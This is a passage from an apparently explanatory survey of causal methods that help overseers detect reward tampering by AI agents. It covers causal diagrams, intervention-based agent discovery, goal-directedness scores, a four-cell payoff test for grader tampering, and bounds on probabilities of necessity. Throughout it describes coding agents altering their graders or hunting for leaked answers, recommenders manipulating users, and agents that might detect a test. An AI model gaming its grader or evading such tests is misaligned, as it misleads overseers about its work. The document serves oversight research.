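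A poor estimate may still leave the behaviour in place. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman imagine a game company whose algorithm picks opponents for new players in order to sell them weapons. A longsword and a flashier, more expensive mace are equally good, and the players know it. Losing to an opponent with a mace makes a player overrate maces, but also teaches the player how to use one. The redesigned algorithm should predict what a player would buy if they had learned to use a mace but still ranked the weapons correctly. Such players never appear in its data, so two models can fit the data equally well and make different predictions about them. If the algorithm's model predicts that they would buy the sword, the manipulation stops. If it predicts that they would buy the mace, the algorithm keeps matching beginners against opponents with maces.

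The inventors of the redesign agreed that an agent with no incentive to control people's opinions may still influence them as a side effect, but replied that an instrumental control incentive captures the agent's instrumental goals. They are right about the definition, but it matters more to an overseer that, as the critics answered, such an agent can learn to act just as if it were manipulating people on purpose. The redesign moves the unidentified quantity from the diagnosis to the training objective, where a wrong guess can bring back the behaviour the designers wanted to prevent. However, Carey points to Carroll and co-authors (2022), who infer the hypothetical clicks from gradual shifts in behaviour over long interactions, under assumptions of their own.

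Farquhar and colleagues also found that a system can cause harm without having an incentive to do so. They simulated recommenders whose users grow fonder of whatever they are shown. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. They therefore require the delicate part to be *stable*, meaning that ordinary behaviour is unlikely to damage it. They think this assumption may be reasonable for an isolated reward function, though they know of no general way to prove stability.

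### What the arrows leave open

A diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot establish that one is present. Models A and B of the coding agent have the same arrows, but the honest agent can gain from an altered grader in only one of them. Carey says that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the diagram admits it. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. A path by which tampering benefits the agent once in a million episodes looks the same as one by which it does so every time, and overseers must still estimate cross-world quantities from data to tell them apart.

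Even a finding that no incentive exists depends on where the designer draws the agent's boundary. Carey gives an example, credited to Paul Christiano, of a Q-learner whose action changes the state of the world, which then determines its reward. If the utility node is the real reward, a path runs from the action through the state to the utility, and the diagram admits an incentive to control the state. But the designer could instead define the agent as only the part of the program that looks up the estimated reward for each action and picks the highest. Its utility is then the estimate, which depends directly on the action, and the incentive on the later state disappears. The program hasn't changed, and any harmful influence on the state is as finely tuned to reward as before. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to show that systems have no incentive to tamper, because the estimates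 come from rewards that passed through the channel.

An agent may also try to tamper when its environment gives it no incentive to. The coding agents that Gui recorded searched for leaked answers in an environment that contained none. A diagram of that environment would correctly show that the search could not benefit them, but the agents may have acquired the habit elsewhere.

### Testing a missing arrow

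Overseers can test some of the arrows that a designer leaves out. To find out whether the reward function affects the world directly, they can change its settings, keep the agent's actions fixed, and see whether anything else changes. To find out whether scores depend on the state alone, they can run the reward function on the same state under different conditions. Everitt and colleagues observe that a reward function takes a string of bits as input, so anyone can query it, whereas the link from the world to the camera takes a state of the world as input and is harder to query. Arrows that start from the designers' intentions are harder still to test, because an experimenter can hardly randomise what the designers want.

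Such tests can refute the claim that an arrow is missing but cannot fully confirm it. One reason is that effects may cancel, as in the coin-flip example, where no randomised trial could reveal that opening the grader's file mattered. Exact cancellation requires a coincidence, though, and the number of possible actions is a bigger obstacle. A missing arrow from the decision to the grader means that *no* action changes the grader in any circumstances. If overseers try a million random commands and the grader never changes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million commands drawn in that way would change it. But there are roughly $10^{470}$ possible commands of 100 tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes) from a vocabulary of 50,000, and a trained agent doesn't draw from them at random, since training favours commands that earn high reward. Some versions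 of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game by making a specific sequence of moves, which random button-pressing would be very unlikely to find.

The best reply is that designers built the structure, so they don't have to discover it by trial and error. Carey argues that the causal relationships often follow directly from the design of the agent and its objective. This is convincing when the code or the order of events rules out the arrow, as when a planner scores every future with a reward function that was fixed before it acted. It is less convincing when the arrow is missing only because of a barrier, such as isolation or encryption of the reward process. Everitt and colleagues themselves do not expect these barriers to keep up with increasingly capable agents. The reply also helps less with large neural networks because, as Carey notes, their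 knowledge of cause and effect may be spread over millions of weights that designers can't easily read or modify. It is weakest when the reward channel includes people. A designer who leaves out the arrow from the agent's answers to its raters' standards is guessing about human psychology, and the diagram looks the same whether an arrow is missing because of such a guess or because the code makes it impossible.

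## Second view: the right experiments reveal the incentive

Researchers who take the second view would use experiments to check whether a diagram's designer was right to leave out an arrow, since overseers can't tell from the diagram itself. If an agent stops altering its grader once it has learned that doing so no longer earns reward, it was probably altering the grader for the reward.

### Agents as systems that adapt

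Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm is an agent by this definition, because it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Someone who saw only the result might think the rock was there to stop the water.

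To make the definition testable, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a companion *mechanism variable*, which sets how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. For the mouse on the icy squares, the ordinary variables are the direction it chooses (D), the square where it ends up (X) and whether it gets the cheese (U). The mechanism of X is the probability p = 0.75 that the mouse ends up where it meant to go, and the mechanism of U is the probability q = 0.9 that the cheese is on the right. The mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. Its chances of getting the cheese are

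$$\text{going right: } 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

$$\text{going left: } 0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.30$$

A mouse that wants cheese therefore goes right. If experimenters change q to 0.1 and the mouse learns this, the two figures swap and it goes left. It would also go left if the cheese stayed mostly on the right but the ice began to carry the mouse the wrong way three times in four. If experimenters made both changes at once, going right would again succeed 70% of the time, so the mouse would keep going right and seem indifferent to both changes. Experimenters therefore have to vary one mechanism at a time.

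If experimenters move the cheese in only one episode, the mouse can't adapt and still goes right. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, call this a *post-policy* change, and call a change that the agent can adapt to *pre-policy*. To predict the effect of a pre-policy change, an analyst alters the game and then works out what the players will choose. For a post-policy change, the analyst works out the players' choices in the original game and then alters it. Mechanism interventions are pre-policy changes, which are the kind a test for tampering needs.

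### From experiments to a diagram

Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the arrows. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, experimenters vary one, hold all variables outside the pair fixed, and check whether the second one responds. In the mouse example, the algorithm finds arrows from the mechanisms of X and U to the mouse's decision rule.

The algorithm then separates what the agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means by cutting variables off from their effects. Once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese affects nothing further, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse still adapts to where the cheese is. It stops only if its choice of direction no longer affects where it ends up. An arrow that passes both checks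 is called *terminal*, and it identifies the agent and its goal. A further algorithm labels the variable at the start of a terminal arrow a utility and the variable at its end a decision.

Such experiments can correct a designer's diagram. The redesigned recommender's diagram, for example, has no path through users' changed opinions. But Kenton and colleagues point out that designers commonly fit such a system's click predictor to past clicks. A change in how posts influence people then changes the click data, which changes the predictor and, in turn, the recommender's policy. After retraining, the recommender has adapted to the way its posts change people, which the redesign was supposed to prevent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path criterion is reliable only if decision rules are the only mechanisms that respond to other mechanisms. Farquhar and colleagues' method of predicting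 clicks can meet this condition, but the diagram looks the same whichever method designers use.

The algorithms also help with Christiano's objection that a designer can make an incentive disappear by drawing the agent's boundary differently. In an actor-critic system, one component (the critic) tries to predict the reward, and another (the actor) chooses the action the critic rates highest. If a designer treats the actor as a fixed part of the environment, the diagram shows no incentive to influence the reward. Interventions would show that the critic adapts to how actions affect the world and the actor adapts to the critic's ratings. A diagram that treats the pair as one agent then correctly shows an instrumental control incentive on the reward. However, Kenton and colleagues worked through these examples on paper and did not run the algorithms on a real system.

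### A payoff test for tampering

The same reasoning suggests a test for the coding agent. In the version considered here, a tampering attempt alters the grader in 60% of episodes and passes only in those, while honest work passes in 50%. Overseers vary two factors, each with two settings, which gives four conditions.

- *Whether altering the grader pays.* Under the live rule, the grader decides the reward in whatever state the agent leaves it. Under the clean-copy rule, overseers score the work with an untouched copy, so an attempt never passes. The grader is equally easy to alter under both rules. If overseers locked the file instead, they would see fewer alterations even from an agent that didn't care about reward.
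- *Whether the agent is informed.* In the informed cells, overseers train the agent under one rule until its behaviour settles. In the uninformed cells, a coin flip picks the rule for each episode, both in training and in the test, and the agent cannot see the result.

An informed agent that maximises reward always tries to alter the grader under the live rule and never does under the clean-copy rule. An uninformed one works honestly under both, because its attempts would pass only 30% of the time on average. The table lists how often the agent tries to alter the grader in this pattern and three others.

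| Informed, altering pays | Informed, altering does not pay | Uninformed, altering pays | Uninformed, altering does not pay | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | The agent alters the grader for the reward |
| Often | Often | Often | Often | A habit, a side effect, or a goal other than this reward |
| Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | The agent cannot alter the grader, has not discovered that it can, or does not gain enough by it |
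| Often | Rarely | Often | Rarely | The agent can detect the rule, or the clean-copy rule itself obstructs alteration |

The uninformed cells serve as a control. Since a coin flip picks the rule, the agent should alter the grader equally often in both cells. If it doesn't, it may have noticed some sign of the rule, such as a delay while overseers fetch the clean copy. Or the clean-copy rule may make alteration harder in a way overseers overlooked. In that case, the difference between the informed cells may have nothing to do with reward.

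Overseers need all four cells because a single one is hard to interpret. They can't tell from Gui's logs, for example, whether the coding agents searched for leaked answers out of habit or because they expected a reward and didn't know there was nothing to find. It would help to train the agents in an environment where such searches are never rewarded and see whether they stop.

An agent that rarely alters the grader in any cell may still have an incentive to do so. In models A and B, where attempts pass as often as honest work, an agent that breaks ties in favour of honest work would never tamper under either rule, even though B contains the formal incentive. The payoff test therefore can't answer the cross-world question that separates the two models. Overseers can use it to learn whether the agent's policy depends on the reward channel, without having to combine the results of two different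 decisions in one episode.

Overseers can learn more from the test by varying the success rate of tampering attempts under the live rule. An agent that only maximises reward switches to tampering once attempts succeed more than half the time. If it switches only at 90%, something other than reward is deterring it, or it hasn't learned the odds accurately. Overseers can check for a terminal arrow by also varying the success rate under the clean-copy rule, where alteration earns nothing. If the agent still tampers more when the grader is easier to alter, it wants the altered grader for its own sake or for some effect missing from the overseers' model.

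### Intention and degrees of goal-directedness

The definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act* depends on the agent's beliefs, which overseers can't see, so the paper adds a behavioural version. In this version, an agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy once experimenters guarantee that outcome. Overseers need to know how the agent's policy would respond to each relevant intervention, but not its utility function. The two versions agree if the agent is optimal under every intervention and departs from its default policy only when it gains by doing so.

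For example, in the video game CoinRun, the agent is supposed to collect a coin, which is normally at the right-hand end of the level. An agent trained on such levels goes to the end even when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places changes course when the coin is moved, which is evidence that it intends to get the coin.

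With the coding agent, overseers could alter the grader themselves before each episode. Honest work and tampering attempts would then both pass every time, so an agent that tampers only when it gains by it would return to honest work. Strictly, the definition requires altering the grader in exactly the episodes where the agent's own attempt would have succeeded, and overseers don't know which those are. This doesn't affect the result in the 60% version, because honest work would pass at least whenever the grader was altered, and so would do no worse than an attempt, whatever the hidden factor.

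A guarantee may also change more than the outcome. In one demonstration, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence may only have revealed what the text was about, or made the model give more weight to avoiding harm, yet the behavioural definition, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Similarly, an agent that finds its grader already altered might conclude that its overseers permit tampering, or that they are testing it.

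MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), reflects how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a given utility predicts its behaviour. For each level of expected utility that is attainable, they find the most random policy that attains it. They then take whichever of these policies best predicts the system's actual choices and compare it with a uniform guess. For a single decision with n options, the score is

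$$\mathrm{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{pa}) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

where π′ ranges over those most random policies. Their example is a mouse that can see whether the cheese is to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives each move an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

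MEG can mislead when applied to tampering. Suppose tampering attempts and honest work each pass half the time. Every policy then earns the same reward, so every policy scores zero for pursuing reward, including one that always tampers. If overseers instead measure how strongly the agent pursues an altered grader, an agent that always tampers and one that never tampers both score 0.69, because MEG treats perfectly avoiding a result as equally strong evidence of goal-directedness as perfectly achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that policies that do worse than chance could be given negative scores, and overseers looking for tampering would need this correction.

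MEG also depends on how easily the agent could succeed by accident. In a gridworld called CliffWorld, the MEG score of an optimal policy fell from 37.8 to 21.4 when the goal grew from one square to two, because more policies then did well. Likewise, an altered grader is weaker evidence of a purpose if ordinary work often alters the grader.

To compute MEG, overseers need the agent's policy or complete records of its episodes. They must also be able to run other policies in the same environment, so logs alone are not enough. MacDermott and colleagues' algorithms need no causal diagram, so hidden confounders are not a problem. But the score describes behaviour only in the situations the agent encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions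 like those in *Discovering Agents* might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

### What overseers have to assume

Kenton and colleagues prove that their method recovers the correct diagram only if experimenters can set every mechanism and measure how the others respond. To measure a decision rule, overseers have to watch many episodes after learning has settled, and an exact measurement would take infinitely many. The proof also assumes that experimenters can make a variable depend on its causes in any way they like. This is feasible when the variable is a scoring script's output, but with a human rater it would mean changing the person's standards at will.

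MacDermott and colleagues object that *Discovering Agents* doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. An analyst can describe the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the method finds an agent only in the description that has them. The result also depends on which ordinary variables the analyst includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if the true utility is missing from the model, their algorithm labels the utility's direct causes as utilities. Overseers who recorded whether the grader was altered but left out the reward could therefore conclude that the agent wanted an altered grader for its own sake.

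The agent also has to learn of the change. A mouse can do this by trial and error. Overseers can tell a language model directly, but OpenAI notes on its alignment blog that models can be suspicious of claims placed in their context. For this reason, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed models' beliefs about the grader by finetuning them on synthetic documents. They also warn that a model may treat what the grader rewards as evidence of what its users want. An obedient agent might therefore start altering the grader because it thinks the new rule shows that its overseers want this. Højmark and colleagues address this by also telling the model that the user or developer wants the opposite of what the grader rewards.

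When several systems learn at once, overseers have to decide which of them to inform about a change. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction between pre-policy and post-policy changes to cases where each agent sees only some of the interventions. For example, overseers might train a coding agent under a new rule while keeping an automated grader unaware of it. If both adapt, the agent's behaviour may change because the grader's did. Hammond and colleagues note that such a game can have several rational outcomes. Overseers could then mistake a shift between outcomes for a response to the payoff.

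Finally, the proof assumes that agents make the best choice in every situation and always settle ties in the same way, which is a strong assumption about a system that learns by exploring. An agent that never altered the grader during training has had no chance to learn that doing so increases its payoff, so it looks the same in the payoff test as an agent that has no use for tampering. Overseers can reduce this problem by including successful alterations among the training examples, but they are then testing whether the agent adopts tampering after being shown how, rather than whether it would discover tampering by itself. If an agent changes its policy with the payoff in either version of the test, that is positive evidence that doesn't depend on perfect optimisation.

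### The training process and the trained model

Most trained policies are not agents by the definition of Kenton and colleagues, who compare them to a thermostat. If someone changed a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would keep operating it as before, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same is true of a reinforcement learning policy with frozen weights and the process that trains it.

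Overseers may therefore have to train the agent again under each rule to fill the informed cells of the payoff test, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. The reliability of a comparison between those cells also depends on the number of training runs, not just the number of episodes, because two runs under the same rule can produce different policies by chance. Even a million episodes from one model per cell could mislead. Overseers could use less compute by fixing a reward rule that the agent never learns about, or by using counterfactual randomisation to show it a false picture of the grader in a single episode, but neither method would show how training adapts.

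Retraining also shifts the test from a particular model to the training process. If models trained under the live rule tamper and models trained under the clean-copy rule do not, overseers have learned that the training process responds to the reward channel, but not why any particular model tampers. One model might tamper because it expects a reward, while another might have acquired a fixed routine that once earned reward and would continue after the reward stopped. The first CoinRun agent shows that a training process can respond to something the resulting agent does not pursue. Training rewarded the agent for collecting coins, and training with coins in other places produced an agent that pursued them, so the process responded to the coin. Yet the agent from the original training walked past a coin to reach the end of the level.

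This difference affects what overseers should do about a tampering model. If the model has only a routine, telling it that altering the grader no longer increases its reward will not help, and overseers have to retrain it. If it tracks the reward, scoring with a clean copy of the grader and informing the model of this may stop the alteration, but the model may then search for another part of the channel to exploit.

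To find out which kind of model they have, overseers must intervene on the model itself, without changing its weights. This is more promising for language models than for a simple policy, because language models can adapt to what they read. *The Reasons that Agents Act* argues that GPT-4 adapts well enough for the behavioural definition of intention to apply approximately. A prompt can also give a model a goal it did not have before. When the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", it steered the conversation towards fruit and stopped once the user had said the word. Experiments on the training process alone could miss such an incentive, because it depends on the instructions a model receives after training.

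## Third view: data give ranges and rankings

Experiments on the coding agent give a range for what an honest agent would gain from an altered grader, but not an exact value. An altered grader changes the result of honest work only in episodes where the work would fail and an edit would succeed. Honest work fails in half of all episodes, and edits succeed in half. These may be the same episodes or entirely different ones, so the gain is between 0 and 50 percentage points.

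Researchers who take the third view would report this range instead of the 25-point estimate, which assumes no hidden common cause and is wrong for both model A and model B.

The range comes from a general rule, the Fréchet inequality. If two events have probabilities a and b, the probability that both happen is at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* applies the rule to nested counterfactuals when only the cross-world assumption is in doubt. The paper also shows that if an unrecorded factor affects both the intermediate variable and the outcome, the data allow the same range for a separable effect as for an effect defined by nested counterfactuals.

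Recording more about each episode helps narrow the range. Suppose half the projects are small and half are large. Honest work passes 80% of the time in small projects and 20% in large ones, and edits succeed at the same rates. Both overall rates are still 50%. But honest work fails only 20% of the time in small projects, and edits succeed only 20% of the time in large ones, so in each group, at most 20% of episodes can be ones where honest work would fail and an edit would succeed. The gain is now between 0 and 20 points, which rules out 25. An analyst could still assume independence within each group, which gives 16 points, but could not use these data to refute that assumption.

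### Would this run have failed without tampering?

Overseers may also want to know about a single pass in which the agent tampered. Suppose another coding agent's logs show the following, per 100 episodes.

| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tampered | 36 | 4 |
| Agent did not tamper | 30 | 30 |

In another set of randomly chosen episodes, the overseers block tampering so that the agent has to work honestly, and 50 in 100 pass. Pearl used the term *probability of necessity* for the probability that a tampered pass would have been a fail without the tampering. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out what can be inferred about it from logs and experiments together.

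The block makes no difference in the 60 episodes where the agent would not have tampered anyway, and 30 of those pass. The other 20 passes under the block must therefore come from the 40 episodes where the agent would have tampered. With tampering, 36 of those 40 pass and 4 fail. At most 4 of the 20 honest passes can come from the 4 failures, so between 16 and 20 come from the 36 tampered passes. The remaining 16 to 20 tampered passes would have failed with honest work, so the probability is between 16/36 (0.44) and 20/36 (0.56).

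In general, with x for tampering, y for a pass, and a prime for "not", the bounds are

$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{P(y)-P(y_{x'})}{P(x,y)}\right\} \le \mathrm{PN} \le \min\left\{1,\ \frac{P(y'_{x'})-P(x',y')}{P(x,y)}\right\}$$

where $P(y_{x'})$ is the pass rate under the block and $P(y'_{x'})$ the failure rate. Here they are (0.66 − 0.50)/0.36 and (0.50 − 0.30)/0.36. Tian and Pearl show that the bounds are *sharp*, meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or further assumptions.

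Overseers need both the logs and the experiment, because either one by itself is consistent with any value from 0 to 1. The logs contain no honest result for the episodes in which the agent tampered, and the experiment does not show how often the agent tampers when left alone.

The range in this example is wide because no episode shows both the result with tampering and the result without it, not because of confounding. Half of the episodes pass under the block, and so do half of those in which the agent chose not to tamper, so there is no sign that the agent tampers more when honest work would fail. If only 40 in 100 episodes passed under the block, the same logs would give a range of 0.72 to 0.83, because the agent would then be tampering mostly where honest work fails.

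Courts face the same question when they decide whether a drug or chemical caused an injury, and they have often held a defendant responsible if exposure more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl show that, without confounding, more than doubling the risk guarantees a probability of necessity above one half, but a smaller increase doesn't guarantee that it is below one half. Tampering raises the agent's pass rate from 50% to 90%, which is less than double, yet the probability of necessity may be as high as 0.56.

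The calculation assumes that the blocked episodes have the same mix of tasks as the logged ones, and that the block prevents tampering without otherwise changing the agent's behavior. If the agent notices the block and gives up, the 50% does not measure how often its honest work would have passed had it kept trying.

### What could refute monotonicity

Overseers get a single number if they assume monotonicity, meaning that tampering never turns a pass into a fail. None of the four failed attempts would then have passed with honest work. The 20 honest passes must therefore all fall among the 36 tampered passes, so the probability is 16/36, or 0.44, the bottom of the range. But the assumption may well be false, since an agent could crash the grader with a clumsy edit or spend so long on the edit that it never finishes the task.

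Monotonicity, the assumption that tampering never does harm, implies that blocking tampering cannot raise the pass rate above the 66% in the logs, and that forcing the agent to tamper in every episode cannot lower it below 66%. Without this assumption, the logs are consistent with a pass rate as high as 70% under the block and as low as 36% under forced tampering. So a rate of 68% under the block or 55% under forced tampering would refute monotonicity.

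The actual figure of 50% under the block is consistent with monotonicity. Tian and Pearl prove that any combination of overall rates that meets these conditions fits some model in which monotonicity holds, so overseers cannot refute it just by collecting more episodes if the rates stay the same. They cannot confirm it that way either, because the same rates also fit a model in which all four failed attempts would have passed with honest work. In that model, the probability is 0.56.

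More detailed data can settle the matter. The table gives two ways in which the same 100 episodes might divide between types of project.

| Type of project | Tampered, passed | Tampered, failed | Honest, passed | Honest, failed | Would pass under the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: very hard | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 of 10 |
| Case 1: all others | 36 | 0 | 30 | 24 | 50 of 90 |
| Case 2: very easy | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
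| Case 2: all others | 36 | 0 | 24 | 30 | 40 of 90 |

In case 1, every failed attempt was on a project that honest work never passes, so tampering did not lose the agent any passes. The probability is 0.44 without assuming monotonicity. In case 2, every failed attempt was on a project that honest work always passes, so monotonicity is false and the probability is 0.56.

*Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (2012) gives the general method of computing the range within each group and then averaging the ranges. Real groupings rarely separate the episodes so cleanly, and not every grouping helps. *Causes of Effects* (2021) states conditions on the causal diagram under which an extra measurement narrows the range. According to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026), knowing only part of the diagram can also narrow the range.

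Overseers can still miss rare harm. If tampering turns a pass into a fail once in a thousand episodes but does the reverse far more often in every group that overseers can distinguish, all the observed rates will be consistent with monotonicity. Then only the system's design can provide good support for monotonicity. For example, a system that scores the work with both the original grader and the altered one, and keeps the higher score, satisfies monotonicity as long as tampering does not affect the work itself.

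### Bounds for any finite model

Tian and Pearl's formula covers one action and one result, each with two values, so it doesn't cover a grader that gives partial credit. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) deals with actions and results that have more values. Earlier researchers had proved their formulas for these cases valid but had checked sharpness only numerically, for variables with three or four values. For longer chains of cause and effect, an analyst who splits a nested counterfactual into parts and adds up the ranges gets a valid range, but perhaps not the narrowest. In some numerical examples in *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, a range calculated this way extended further at one end than a range that allowed for more hidden causes.

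*Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a method for any causal diagram whose observed variables have finitely many values. The hidden factors can be anything, such as the wording of a task or the state of a server. They matter only because they affect how each observed variable responds to its causes, and each variable can respond in only finitely many ways. Analysts can therefore replace the hidden factors with a finite list of types without losing any possible answer to a counterfactual question.

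In the grader example, the grader's state can respond to the agent's two actions in 4 ways, and the result can respond to the four combinations of action and grader state in 16 ways. That makes 64 types of episode, each with an unknown probability. The experiments show that honest work never alters the grader, that an altered grader passes everything, and that a failed edit never passes, which rules out all but four types. These differ only in whether an edit would succeed and whether honest work would pass. The experiments also show that an edit would succeed in half of episodes and that honest work would pass in half, so the only remaining unknown is the share of episodes in which an edit would succeed and honest work would fail. That share can be anything from 0 to one half, which gives the range of 0 to 50 points.

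For a larger diagram, a computer does the same search, looking for the probabilities that minimize and then maximize the answer while reproducing every rate the overseers have measured. If the diagram contains several independent hidden factors, the probabilities of their types multiply, so the quantities in the search are polynomials. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting range is sharp.

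The number of types grows very fast, and an exact search can take exponentially long. Zhang and colleagues therefore also offer an approximation that samples many models that fit the data and reports the spread of the results. They tested it on a large trial of stroke treatments, after filtering the data to imitate hidden confounding, to bound patients' average health after aspirin alone on a scale from 0 to 3. The true value was 1.34. Their method gave a range of 0.44 to 2.32, and an older method gave 0.31 to 2.87. The new range is narrower but still covers more than half of the scale.

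A sharp range also depends on the diagram being correct. If a designer leaves out an arrow from the agent's action to the grader, the search excludes all models with that arrow, and the true answer may lie outside the range.

### Choosing the next experiment

Overseers who find a range too wide can look for the experiment that would narrow it most. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* ranks experiments by how much each is guaranteed to narrow the range, whatever its result. This guarantee is useful because overseers have to choose an experiment before they know its result.

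For the tampered passes, this rule gives a clear answer from the logs alone. Before any experiment, the range is 0 to 1. Forcing the agent to tamper in every episode would not narrow it, because that adds information only about episodes in which the agent would otherwise have worked honestly. Blocking tampering guarantees a range no wider than 4/36, or 0.11, whatever the pass rate turns out to be, because the only remaining unknown is what honest work would have achieved in the four attempts where tampering failed. So the more reliably an agent's tampering succeeds, the more precisely overseers can learn how many of its passes depended on it.

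Finding the best set of experiments for a budget is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. But overseers can use the causal diagram to rule out many useless candidates with little computation. An experiment is useless, for example, if the logs already determine its result or if the hidden factors behind the question don't affect it. In tests on random diagrams and standard benchmark networks, such checks removed between 50% and 88% of candidates on average.

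The method also treats assumptions as candidates for investigation and gives each a cost. In a survey of 5,833 people, the effect of physical activity on the chance of not having diabetes could be anywhere from −0.445 to 0.419, a width of 0.864. The paper assigns a cost of 1 unit to settling whether activity ever causes diabetes, which would narrow the range by at least 0.44. A trial that made people active would cost 2 units and narrow it by at least 0.50. With 3 units to spend, the best choice is to settle that question and run a trial that makes people *inactive*, for a reduction of 0.78. The trial that makes people active is the better of the two trials by itself, but it narrows the range very little further once the question is settled.

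Overseers could assign a price to assuming monotonicity for tampering in the same way, but they would have to set it carefully. Adopting an assumption takes no effort, so its price should reflect the risk that it is false, which the method does not estimate. Requiring a guarantee can also be too cautious. One experiment in the diabetes example is not guaranteed to narrow the range, but it would narrow it by 0.49 on average over its possible results, more than the assumption does at the same price.

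### Ranking agents that game a payment rule

Sometimes the data show which agent is worse even when the best range they give is open at one end. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg et al., 2024) studies Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. The government pays contracted insurers more for patients with more diagnoses, and some insurers report diagnoses that their patients do not have. This costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year. Auditors cannot check every insurer, so they want to start with the worst.

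In the model of Chang and colleagues, an insurer p whose patients truly have a condition at rate $d^*_p$ reports the rate d that maximises

$$R(d) - \lambda_p\, c(d - d^*_p)$$

Here R is the payment and c is the cost of exaggerating. The *gaming deterrence parameter* $\lambda_p$ measures the insurer's aversion to gaming, so the worst offenders have the lowest values. The government sees the reported rate of diagnoses but not the true rate. The insurer must have little aversion to gaming if every reported diagnosis is false, but its aversion could be arbitrarily high if nearly all are genuine. The data therefore give a lower bound on $\lambda_p$ but no upper bound.

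Ranking insurers by that lower bound can put them in the wrong order. Suppose that the payment equals the reported rate and the cost is the square of the exaggeration. Insurer 1 has an aversion of 10 and reports that 10% of its patients have the condition, when 5% do. Insurer 2 has an aversion of 30 and sicker patients, and it reports about 14% when the true rate is 12%. The lower bounds are 5 for insurer 1 and 3.66 for insurer 2, so insurer 2 looks less averse to gaming, although it is three times as averse and exaggerates less.

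Comparing the rates the two insurers would report for the same patients gives their correct order. For a group with a true rate of 5%, insurer 1 would report 10% and insurer 2 about 6.7%. Chang and colleagues prove that, in their model, the insurer that would report the higher rate for the same patients always has the lower aversion. No patient has both insurers, but analysts can estimate the average effect of switching from one to the other by comparing similar patients. They can therefore rank the insurers by aversion, even though they cannot identify how averse each one is.

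The proof needs several assumptions. Some are open to checking. The payment has to rise with the reported rate, and anyone can read this from the payment rule. Each insurer must also have some patients of every kind, which the records show at least roughly. Chang and colleagues say that two others are statistically unverifiable:

- Insurers choose their reports to maximise the utility in the model.
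- Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, which insurer a patient has is unrelated to what any insurer would report about that patient. Statisticians call this conditional exchangeability.

The model also assumes that all insurers face the same cost function and that gaming explains every gap between the reported rate and the true one. Billing records cannot confirm either assumption, because an insurer whose doctors are better at finding diabetes would look the same as one that invents diagnoses. A thorough audit could tell the two apart, but the ranking is meant to reduce the need for audits.

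When the assumptions hold, the method can work well. Chang and colleagues simulated 20 agents whose populations differed strongly. With seven audits, their best method found 86% of the five worst offenders on average, against 52% for outlier detection. Ranking by reported rate did worse than chance when the differences were largest. When the populations did not differ, the new method had no advantage over outlier detection.

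The evidence from real records is much weaker. Chang and colleagues ranked US states by diabetes diagnoses among 37,893 Medicare patients and compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's health care. The strongest positive correlation, 0.29, was with the share of for-profit firms among certain therapy providers. Its p-value was 0.036, but about five of the 104 statistics would have p-values below 0.05 by chance even if none were related to the ranking.

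Unlike Medicare, overseers of AI agents can assign tasks at random, which makes conditional exchangeability true by design. But the model also requires the true rate to depend on the patients and not on the insurer, whereas a coding agent's honest pass rate depends on its skill. A skilled honest agent and a mediocre one that tampers could have the same pass rate on the same tasks. The method is better suited to agents that report on something they did not produce, such as models that screen the same set of transactions for fraud and are rewarded for each one they flag. Even then, the agents must be about equally good at spotting fraud. A ranking also does not show whether the agent ranked as gaming least is honest or just games less than the others.

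### When a range is enough

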